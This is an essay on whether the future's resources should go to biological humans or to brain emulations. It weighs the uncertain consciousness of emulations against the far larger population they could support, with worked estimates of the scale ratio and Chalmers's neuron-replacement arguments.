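# Biological humans or brain emulations: weighing certainty of consciousness against scale

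## The choice between biological humans and brain emulations

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human being. If it becomes possible, biological humans, whose minds run on living human brains, could still remain the main inhabitants of Earth and perhaps of space habitats far into the future, or emulations could take over most of the available energy and matter. A computer needs no farmland or breathable air, so the same resources would probably support far more emulations than humans. But an emulation might work, argue and seem to fall in love without having any experience at all.

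The choice is therefore between greater certainty that the population is conscious and a larger population. A future could also include both humans and emulations, but it makes sense to compare the two pure options first, because the value of any mixture depends on them.

### Consciousness, emulation and credence

A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, uses the word in this sense for seeing, hearing, feeling and thinking, and points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter". A complete physical description of a mouse would cover everything the mouse does and how it does it, but would still seem to leave open whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse. Intelligence is easier to establish, since an observer can do so from structure and behaviour alone.

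Consciousness matters here because of its link to value. Chalmers holds that a life without it would have far less meaning and value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) goes further in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggesting that most people would not value even a very complex system for its own sake unless they thought it capable of conscious experience. Comparisons between humans and emulations usually take the stronger view, under which an unconscious emulation has value only as a tool.

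A brain emulation is a computer system that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation as Anders Sandberg and Bostrom did in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it starts from the same state and gets the same inputs, but it can use any internal process. An emulation must also produce those outputs by the same process as its target, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

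Their example is a language model (an AI system that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

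An emulation takes its structure from somebody's brain, while an AI system's internal structure is shaped by training to fit examples. Some brain models are more like trained AI systems than their names suggest. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years. Such a model could predict brain activity very well without working the way a brain does.

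People often call making an emulation "uploading". In one version that Chalmers describes, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer, destroying the original. In another, tiny devices replace neurons one at a time. Either way, the person being uploaded faces the questions of whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. Only the first question matters to the choice between populations, because a conscious emulation would have a life that could go well or badly even if it were a new person.

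Nobody can measure whether emulations are conscious, so the decision has to depend on credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Here, p is the credence that emulations are conscious. Someone whose p is 0.3 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that emulations as a class are conscious and a 70 per cent chance that none of them is. This is different from expecting three emulations in ten to be conscious. Using a single p is a simplification, because a digital emulation, which runs as software on a conventional computer, may deserve a different credence from an emulation on hardware whose parts physically connect like neurons.

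### Why the human case is more secure

Each person knows directly only that they themselves are conscious, and has to infer that others are. Philosophers have long worried that one case is a weak basis for a conclusion about billions. But the inference to other humans is a small step, because they have the same kind of brain, made of the same kinds of cells, with the same pattern of development and evolutionary history. If only one person were conscious, the difference responsible would have to leave no trace in anatomy or behaviour. Moving someone to a space habitat doesn't weaken the inference, since their brain stays the same.

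Biological humans are also the more certain case because researchers use them to test theories of consciousness. Researchers would reject a theory that implied normal waking humans feel nothing, but they disagree a great deal about systems less like humans, including emulations. An emulation would share the organisation of a human brain but not its material, metabolism or history of growth. Whether we can infer that it is conscious depends on which of the features humans share justify that inference about other humans.

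Asking an emulation whether it is conscious would tell us almost nothing about whether it is. Chalmers imagines a perfect upload in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of every neuron, and of any other brain component that matters. If the original person would have said "I am conscious", the upload will say so too, whether or not it has any experience, because it copies the machinery that produced the sentence.

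Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising credences on new evidence, makes the point exact. Write C for "the emulation is conscious" and r for its report of feeling. Then:

P(C given r) / P(not-C given r) = [P(r given C) / P(r given not-C)] × [P(C) / P(not-C)]

For a perfect emulation of someone who would make the report, both probabilities in the first bracket on the right are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and hearing the report leaves the odds unchanged. A missing report would be evidence about the quality of the copying.

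A functionalist, who thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised and what it does, will object that a faithful emulation cannot lack experience, so the second of those probabilities describes an impossible case. That may be right, but then the reason to believe the emulation is conscious is functionalism, and the emulation's own report adds no evidence. Human testimony avoids this problem because people rarely use it to settle whether someone feels anything. A doctor who asks a patient where it hurts already assumes the patient can feel pain.

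### Two options and two states of the world

Decision theorists lay out a choice like this by listing the options against the states of the world, which are the possible circumstances the decider cannot control. This choice has two options and two states.

| | Emulations are conscious | Emulations are not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go mainly to biological humans | A smaller conscious population, and a much larger one that never exists | The same smaller conscious population |
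| Resources go mainly to emulations | Very many conscious lives | An empty future |

An empty future is one full of activity in which nothing, or almost nothing, is conscious.

The top row has the same number of actual lives in both columns, which is the appeal of the biological option. The bottom row contains both the best outcome and the worst. Neither option dominates the other (neither is at least as good in every state and better in some), so choosing between them requires judgments about p, how many more lives the emulation option would support, and how much risk is acceptable.

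Either mistake would be hard to notice. If people choose the biological option and emulations would have been conscious, those conscious lives never happen, and nobody is around to miss them. If people choose emulations and emulations are not conscious, they would still report rich inner lives, and an outside observer would see the same thriving society as if they were conscious. *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the special danger of a future with non-conscious emulations is that people may never be able to tell whether they are heading for one.

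The table is also based on the assumption that the conscious lives in it are good, which they may not be. Bostrom describes a possible future in which competition among uploads leaves them conscious but fit only for constant drudgery, with no room for humour, love or play. Holding quality of life equal across the two populations separates the question of whether emulations are conscious from the question of whether their lives would be good.

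### From the uninhabited society to the zombie universe

The picture in the bottom right cell comes from the same paper by Bostrom, in a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single cognitive modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that fit a common standard are more productive, so uploads begin to outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually outcompete those who prefer to keep their minds whole. The result might be an economy of extraordinary wealth and technical power with no conscious being in it to benefit, which Bostrom called an uninhabited society. In *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the idea to a wide audience, Bostrom repeated the argument and added the image of a Disneyland without children.

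In the 2004 paper, Bostrom writes that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference. The uploads in the paper's scenario are conscious at first, and consciousness disappears later as competition pulls minds away from the human design. The worry behind the choice between humans and emulations is that consciousness could be lost for a different reason, because even a perfectly faithful emulation might never have been conscious.

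A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum took up that version, supposing that only biological life can be conscious and considering what a galaxy full of digital people would then be like. It describes four outcomes and calls the three bad ones "zombie universes". In the good outcome, unconscious digital people do the dull work and biological humans live in luxury, which might well be better than a world that never invented digital people. In "malicious extinction", digital people fight humans for space or resources and win. In "consensual extinction", every human chooses to upload, perhaps because digital life looks more comfortable and everyone believes it is conscious, and no conscious experience remains. In "tragic curtailment", a small number of humans survive, either pampered or serving the machines, while digital people occupy everything else.

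The choice is about whether biological humans keep the resources they need to live in large numbers. If they do, a world can build any number of emulations and still count as a good outcome, the top row of the table. Under tragic curtailment, the future is nearly empty even though no one has died out.

In a reply to the post, one reader observed that a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, could welcome a zombie universe, since it would contain no suffering. This disagreement is about how to rank the cells and does not depend on p.

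The other reply corrected a confusion in the post, which had treated belief in the possibility of philosophical zombies as the reason to doubt digital consciousness. A philosophical zombie, in the strict sense, is a physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experience, and philosophers dispute whether one is even possible. An emulation is a different physical object with the same organisation as a brain, so whether it would be conscious is a separate question, and finding zombies easy to imagine is not by itself evidence about p. Chalmers thinks zombies are possible in principle, but also that, given the laws of nature in this world, a good enough upload would be conscious. Ned Block, according to the reply, thinks zombies are impossible and that only biological minds are conscious.

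### Where emulation stands in late 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming and eating, with a model of a fly's brain flickering beside it. The chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's technical account, is much more careful.

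The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, which earlier researchers took from a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, after which the software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and turns their activity into instructions such as "go forward" or "groom". The body's movement changes its sensory input, and the loop starts again.

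Eon Systems says that its model neurons are simple units that add up input and fire at a threshold, and that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The developers chose some links between brain and body by hand, and the body's controllers had already been trained to walk using data from real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and the demonstration simulates none of them. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

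Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington later showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that they attached the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that an emulation has to match the internal activity of the living brain, and that success at a task cannot establish this. Behaviour therefore cannot show that a system is an emulation, or that an actual emulation feels anything.

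Zanichelli and colleagues found that no one had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. The largest human sample that researchers had mapped down to individual synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and they had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the project's short summary, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

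Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness out of their survey, but they ask how much biology an emulation has to include, which affects both sides of the comparison. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, or the states of individual molecules. Until experiments on small animals narrow this down, it will be unclear how much detail an emulation of a human brain needs and how much computing one emulated person would require.

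## Estimating how many lives each option could support

The scale ratio, written R, is the number of emulated lives that the resources for one biological human life could support:

R = resources needed for one human life / resources needed for one emulated life

If R is 1,000, the resources that keep one person alive for a century could instead run a thousand emulations for a century each. R matters to the choice because a large enough population might make up for a low credence that its members are conscious. Published estimates imply values of R from a few thousand to 10²³. Most of that spread comes from how much room and sunlight each author allowed the humans, rather than from differences in computing.

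### Counting lives by sunlight

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates how many people Earth, the Solar System, the Milky Way and the reachable universe could support, both as biological humans and as digital persons. The estimates are in lives per century, which roughly equals the population at any one time if lifespans are about a hundred years.

Newberry takes the United Nations projection of about 11 billion people on Earth in 2100 and assumes the population stays at that level, which rounds to 10¹⁰. For digital minds, Newberry assumes that computers will convert solar energy into consciousness about as efficiently as brains convert food energy, at roughly 20 watts per mind, and that 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight is available to power them. This gives about 140 trillion digital lives per century, or 10¹⁴ after rounding, so R on Earth is about 10,000. Newberry's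 digital persons need not be emulations, but the estimate also applies to emulations because a human brain uses 20 watts.

The calculation behind the 140 trillion figure is slightly muddled. The main text gives the total sunlight at the Earth's surface as 1,730 terawatts, which seems to be 1 per cent of the actual total. A footnote correctly starts from 170,000 terawatts and takes 1 per cent, but then divides by 12 watts instead of 20. Dividing by 20 watts gives 85 trillion, which still rounds to 10¹⁴.

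For the Solar System, Newberry argues that the limit is energy rather than land, because settlers would do better to build habitats in open space than to live on other planets. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that reaches Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by two billion and gets 2 × 10¹⁹ humans. If digital minds use 20 watts each, 1 per cent of the Sun's output supports about 10²³ of them. R is then about 5,000, which is close to the Earth figure given how rough these numbers are.

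That agreement is not independent confirmation, because both populations grow in proportion to sunlight and the ratio between them, R, therefore stays constant. R depends on how much sunlight each kind of mind requires. On Earth, 170,000 terawatts shared among 10¹⁰ people is 17 megawatts each. A digital mind uses 20 watts, but only 1 per cent of sunlight is available to it, so it needs 2 kilowatts of sunlight. Dividing 17 megawatts by 2 kilowatts gives an R of 8,500.

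The human estimate allows 17 megawatts of sunlight per person, although a person runs on about 100 watts of food. Nearly all of that sunlight falls on oceans, deserts and forests and feeds nobody. Newberry calls the estimate highly conservative, which suits a report meant to show that the future could be very large. It is a problem in a comparison, however, because Newberry is much less conservative about digital minds. They are allowed 1 per cent of the sunlight, while the 100 watts that a person eats is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of 17 megawatts. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider it at least plausible that technology will eventually let the human population reach something like 1 trillion. If Earth alone held that many, R there would drop from 10,000 to 100 without any change in the computers.

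### A missing factor of 100,000

Newberry's next step is to multiply the Solar System figures by the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is at least 100 billion (10¹¹). For humans that should give

2 × 10¹⁹ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10³⁰ lives per century

but the report has 10²⁵. The same step on the digital side is correct: 10²³ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁴. Anyone who divides the two published figures will conclude that the galaxy could support a billion times as many digital minds as humans. With the multiplication corrected, R is about 5,000 again, as it must be, since every extra star brings sunlight for both.

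The slip also affects the figures for the reachable universe, where Newberry multiplies the 10²⁵ by several billion galaxies and the ratio again comes out at 10⁹. A set of sample inputs for Newberry's model also uses 10⁹ as the resource efficiency of digital lives relative to biological ones for "an extremely conservative reader". That figure may not have come from the faulty rows, but the report's own assumptions about energy support only about 10⁴, and a conservative reader would use a lower figure still.

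Greaves and MacAskill reprinted the Milky Way figure without correcting it. The correct product is 100,000 times larger than the one they printed, so the error does not weaken their argument, which only requires the expected number of future people to be very large. The error does matter for the choice between humans and emulations, because it exaggerates the advantage of emulations by the same factor.

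R is best calculated from the populations in Newberry's table, not from the columns for each scenario's duration and total number of lives. The table lists the Solar System scenario as lasting 10⁸ centuries in the human row and 10⁷ in the digital row, although the text gives a single figure of 25 million centuries. Dividing the total lives therefore gives an R ten times smaller than dividing the populations.

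### Bostrom's planets, habitats and computers

The largest values of R come from three estimates in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three start from the number of stars a civilisation could reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, and probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 2 × 10²⁰.

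Bostrom first estimates how many human lives planets could support. He supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives a century, that is 10¹⁶ lives per planet, or about 10³⁵ lives in total with the faster probes. The second estimate replaces planets with O'Neill cylinders, rotating space habitats whose inhabitants live on the inner surface, and raises the total to perhaps 10⁴³.

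The third is for emulations. A Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors around a star, would capture about 10²⁶ watts. Bostrom assumes computers that work close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. One star could then power 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Bostrom takes 10¹⁸ operations per second as a typical estimate for running one emulation, so a subjective century costs about 10²⁷ operations. The rest is multiplication and division:

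10⁴⁷ operations per second per star × 10²⁰ stars = 10⁶⁷ operations per second

10⁶⁷ operations per second × 10¹⁸ seconds of starlight = 10⁸⁵ operations

10⁸⁵ operations / 10²⁷ operations per life = 10⁵⁸ lives

Dividing 10⁵⁸ by 10³⁵ gives an R of 10²³, and dividing 10⁵⁸ by 10⁴³ gives 10¹⁵. Newberry mentions the first ratio in a footnote and warns that Bostrom's numbers were never meant as a scaling law. Bostrom offers the totals as conservative estimates of how much is at stake in the long-term future, and the ratio of two conservative estimates could be too high or too low.

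In this case it is far too high, for several reasons. A billion people around one star in ten is an average of 100 million per star, and those people use almost none of the starlight. Computers around a star use nearly all of its light and run 10²⁹ emulations at once. They also run for about 30 billion years, while the planets are inhabited for one billion.

The habitats look more comparable but are also very thinly populated. If they lasted as long as the computers, 10⁴³ lives would mean between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ people per star at any one time, each with roughly a terawatt of starlight or more.

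### Giving both populations the same energy budget

It would be fairer to suppose that people build for humans as economically as they build for emulations. The following example is an illustration and comes from neither Newberry nor Bostrom. Suppose humans live in space habitats and each eats about 100 watts' worth of food, a little over 2,000 kilocalories a day. If crops turn 1 per cent of the sunlight they receive into food, each person needs 10 kilowatts of sunlight. With Newberry's 2 kilowatts for each digital mind,

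R = 10,000 watts / 2,000 watts = 5

The computers are the same ones that gave an R of about 10,000 on Earth.

An R of 5 is probably too low even for computers like these. People in a habitat need heat, light, clean air and industry as well as food, and if each person needs 100 kilowatts, R would be 50. An efficiency of 1 per cent is also too low for a machine that runs on solar panels. Ordinary panels manage about 20 per cent, so an emulation would need only 100 watts of sunlight. Together, these changes raise R to 1,000.

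R could also be less than 1. At the original 1 per cent, an emulation that drew more than 100 watts of electricity would need more sunlight than the person in the habitat. Many desktop computers already draw more than that without running an emulation.

Better computers could push R much higher. The Sun's output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so if Bostrom's near-limit computers ran 10²⁹ emulations on it, each would use about 4 milliwatts, one five-thousandth of what a brain uses. Against habitats at 10 kilowatts per person,

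R = 10,000 watts / 0.004 watts = 2.5 million

Nobody has built such computers, but even this is not an upper limit. Bostrom notes that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, or waiting for the universe to cool could allow more computation from the same energy.

The result also depends on how much computing one mind takes. Bostrom's earlier paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain, scaled up from the computing needed to reproduce what a piece of the retina does. A second estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. If 10¹⁴ were enough, R would rise from 2.5 million to 25 billion. But if a faithful emulation had to include much more of the brain's chemistry, R would shrink in proportion. At 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations per second, an emulation on near-limit hardware would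 need as much energy as the human in the habitat.

A civilisation that tried to fill the Solar System with habitats might run short of suitable matter long before it ran short of sunlight. The Sun could supply 4 × 10²² people with 10 kilowatts each, but dividing the entire mass of the Earth among them would leave each person with about 150 kilograms for soil, air, walls and their own body.

Emulations also need matter, but perhaps far less than biological humans do. The same paper by Bostrom describes engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, that is enough for a thousand emulations. An R based only on energy is therefore a reasonable guide while matter is plentiful, but probably an underestimate when the Solar System is close to full.

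| R | What the humans get | What the emulations get | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Habitats, 10 kilowatts of sunlight each | 20 watts each, from 1 per cent of the sunlight | Worked example, with Newberry's digital minds |
| 10⁴ | 17 megawatts of sunlight each, as on Earth | 20 watts each, from 1 per cent of the sunlight | Newberry, with the Milky Way figure corrected |
| 2.5 × 10⁶ | Habitats, 10 kilowatts of sunlight each | About 4 milliwatts each, near the physical limit | Worked example, with Bostrom's computers |
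| 10¹⁵ | Thinly populated habitats, 10⁴³ lives in all | Near-limit computers, 10⁵⁸ lives in all | Bostrom |
| 10²³ | A billion people on a planet at one star in ten, 10³⁵ lives in all | Near-limit computers, 10⁵⁸ lives in all | Bostrom |

Only the rows for 5 and 2.5 million treat the two populations alike, and they differ only in how good they assume computers will become. The 10⁴ row covers only what the sunlight falling on a planet could support if computers replaced its ten billion people. The last two rows mostly reflect how little of the available starlight the humans would be using, so they shouldn't be used as exchange rates between the two kinds of life.

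R compares two uses of the same resources, so it also leaves out any difference in how many resources each population could reach. Greaves and MacAskill point out that digital minds would find interstellar travel much easier and could live in a wider variety of places. If emulations could spread at 99 per cent of the speed of light and humans at only half of it, Bostrom's star counts imply that emulations would reach about 33 times as many stars. Relative to the human population, the emulation population would then be about 33 times as large as R alone implies.

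### Speed, copies and counting minds

An emulation could run faster or slower than the brain it came from. One that ran a thousand times faster would live through a subjective century in about five weeks, using about a thousand times as many operations per second. Speed doesn't affect Bostrom's 10⁵⁸, because that figure is based on the computation each subjective century requires. Newberry's figures are for minds that exist during a calendar century on 20 watts each, so they apply to emulations running at ordinary human speed.

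R also depends on whether subjective time or clock time matters morally. Mogensen raises this question in *Welfare and felt duration*, partly because digital persons might live through far more subjective time than humans in the same period. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* lists it as unresolved. If welfare depended on clock time, the fast emulation would get only five weeks of good life from a century's worth of energy, and R for emulations like it would fall a thousandfold. But the same view implies that slowing an emulation to a thousandth of normal speed would cut its yearly energy use a thousandfold with no loss of value. It seems strange to value a nearly frozen mind so highly, so subjective time looks like the better measure when processor speed is the only difference.

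Counting lives also treats every life as equally good. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom introduce the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, and suggest that uploaded humans could have some of the relevant properties. If they are right, R understates how much well-being emulations could get from a given amount of energy, provided the emulations are conscious.

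Copies are harder to count. The easiest way to fill a computer with emulations is to run the same file many times, but it isn't obvious that a second identical run adds anything. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two atom-for-atom identical brains in the same conscious state. Under the view he calls Duplication, each brain has its own stream of experience, while under Unification there is a single stream with two physical bases. If Unification is true, a million identical emulations running in sync amount to one life, and R for that population is a million times smaller than it would be if each emulation counted separately.

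Bostrom defends Duplication, mainly by showing what Unification would permit. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would be harmless, because the copy would add no pain. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would then already exist, and under Unification nobody could cause any more.

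Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. The cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers will measure 3.1 by chance. An observer can trust a reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible reading would occur just once, so correct readings would no longer be more common.

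Bostrom could find only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, which a surgeon swaps a small piece at a time until all their matter has changed places. He argued that you never move across the table at any single step, yet you end up on the other side, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that the case may be puzzling for personal identity, but that there are two streams of experience at every stage, whoever they belong to.

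Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, describes a case that counts against giving each identical copy full value. A hundred identical simulations of our world are running, and the organisation that pays for them is nearly out of money. It can keep one simulation for certain, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all. Both options save one simulation on average, so someone who gives each copy full value should be indifferent. Wei Dai would keep the one for certain, and guesses that most people would too.

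A reader of the post attributed this to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people are risk averse about money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last, and that nobody had yet explained why the same should be true of copies. Wei Dai admits that the intuition has the awkward implication that a person's death in this branch of the quantum world would hardly matter if copies of them survive in other branches.

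Bostrom's arguments seem stronger on how many experiences there are than on how much those experiences are worth. Someone could accept that two identical brains have two streams of experience and still think the second stream adds less value than the first. This disagreement would affect few emulations in a varied society, because copies that meet different people or do different work soon stop being identical. It would matter far more if somebody filled a galaxy with copies of one supposedly ideal mind enjoying one supposedly ideal moment, an outcome that Wei Dai thinks would have little value.

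Some people reject counting copies for a different reason, which is that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes this view. Bostrom's paper shows why someone might think so with an example in which someone slices every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and slips insulation into the cut. With perfect insulation there are two computers running the same mind, and with no insulation there is one. If the insulation lets signals through some of the time, it is hard to say whether there are one or two. Bostrom answers that the quantity of experience can be a fraction, so a machine built from unreliable parts might support 0.85 of a mind, though the experience would feel no different from the inside.

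Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, finds a related problem in existing hardware. Chip clusters that run large language models often interweave the calculations for many conversations. If one of those calculations would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear what to conclude about it when it is interwoven with others. Anyone running emulations on shared chips would have the same incentive to interweave them.

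*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes how counting computations, as Bostrom did, avoids the question of how to define an individual. But the total then depends on how fully the machines are used, and someone still has to decide what a given number of operations means. Bostrom assumed that one emulation requires 10¹⁸ operations per second, and his estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives depends on that assumption.

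## The case that an emulation would be conscious

The main reason to expect an emulation to be conscious is functionalism, the view that consciousness depends only on how a system is organised and what its parts do. On this view, neurons matter only because of the job they do, and parts made of something else could do it instead. Computational functionalism adds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

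Functionalists disagree about which functions matter. Supporters of global workspace theory think a mental state is conscious when it is available to many processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Supporters of higher-order thought theory think a state is conscious when the system has a thought about it. The two groups could disagree about an AI system that met only one of these conditions, but they should agree about a good emulation, because it copies the organisation of a brain that already does whatever consciousness requires. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, describes and then criticises the familiar view that a simulation of a human brain in every detail would have what is needed, even if nobody knew which details mattered.

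Some philosophers think that the body, or even a phone, is part of the mind, so copying only the brain would leave out part of the mind. In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) considers this a small obstacle, since anyone who could copy a whole brain could also give the copy a virtual body and objects to interact with.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument for functionalism about consciousness in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences.

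A functional organisation, in this sense, consists of a number of components, the states each component can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on earlier states and inputs, and how they produce outputs. It doesn't matter what the components are made of. The description has to be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and Chalmers thinks that for a brain, the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

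The "fading qualia" version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with exactly the same functional organisation as a conscious person would feel nothing, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into that system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The person's organisation would never change, so their behaviour and judgements wouldn't either.
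3. Experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade along the way.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step. One neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would then make the difference between rich experience and none, and no known law of nature has a jump like that.
5. It is also very unlikely to fade, because someone halfway along would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they were experiencing.
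6. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon system would be conscious.

Chalmers imagines the halfway person, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a very mild twinge. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that those patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

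John Searle suggested that a person in this position might realize they were going blind and try to cry out, but hear their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could correspond to this new belief or to the person's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips are doing what the old neurons did.

### Switching between neurons and silicon

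If the fading argument works, the silicon system has some experience, but it might still see blue where the original person saw red. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out.

Suppose the silicon system sees blue where the person sees red. Somewhere between the two there must be a pair of stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth, install it in the person's head as a backup, and add a switch. Flipping the switch should make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. But the person's functional organisation is the same in both positions, so they would notice no change, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe than Joe's case. The same test applies if the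 silicon system has no experience, except that the apple would switch between vivid and faint.

Doing the experiment would settle little. The subject would certainly report that nothing had changed, but people who doubt that silicon can support experience also expect that report. The argument depends instead on the claim that rational, attentive people notice large changes in their experience.

Chalmers concedes that the argument doesn't rule out that speed alone alters experience, because a circuit that runs at a different speed can't be swapped into a working brain. This might matter for emulations that run a thousand times faster than people, although Chalmers finds it arbitrary that speed should alter experience when nothing else does. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers has since come to think the fading argument is the stronger of the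 two.

### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

Both arguments assume that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. Godfrey-Smith doubts this. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he points out that small molecules such as nitric oxide diffuse through the brain and alter the connections between neurons, and that blood vessels and glial cells also release and absorb these molecules. Neurons also change with use, so a neuron responds differently each time the same stimulus is repeated.

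In the later talk, Godfrey-Smith adds that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense, because functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two parallel processes might drift slightly out of step. As surgeons replaced more neurons, these differences would add up, and the person's behaviour would change along with their brain. In that case nothing guarantees that their experience would stay the same.

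Chalmers replies that a neuron's output varies randomly within some range, so a chip whose output stays within that range performs as well as the neuron reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares single operations, whereas a brain's activity keeps changing how the brain operates, so small differences compound.

The differences probably would compound, but this only shows that the chips would make the person different from who they would otherwise have been. A fever or a strong coffee also changes the timing of activity across the brain, and people with either remain conscious. To conclude that the person would be unconscious, Godfrey-Smith needs a reason to think that silicon would lose something experience depends on. The reason he suggests, which he presents as a conjecture, is that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, which ordinary computers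 lack.

Chalmers could also say that the principle of organisational invariance would still hold if silicon can't do a neuron's job, because it only covers systems with the same organisation. This is correct, but it would be little help to someone deciding whether to fill a galaxy with emulations, who needs to know whether the machines people can build would be conscious.

Robert Long (2022) points out in *Digital people* that Godfrey-Smith's objection is itself a kind of functionalism, since Godfrey-Smith thinks biology matters because of what it does. Long also points out that replacing a neuron is harder than simulating one. A replacement has to fit inside a living head and exchange molecules with its neighbours in real time, whereas a simulation can represent the molecules, blood flow and glial cells along with the neuron. Godfrey-Smith accepts that someone could in principle build such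 a model from scratch.

### Does experience have to vanish or fade?

Mogensen accepts that the chips would work but disputes the next step. Consciousness might be a certain pattern of activity in a brain, much as water is H2O in liquid form. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that the thing with the pattern is still a brain.

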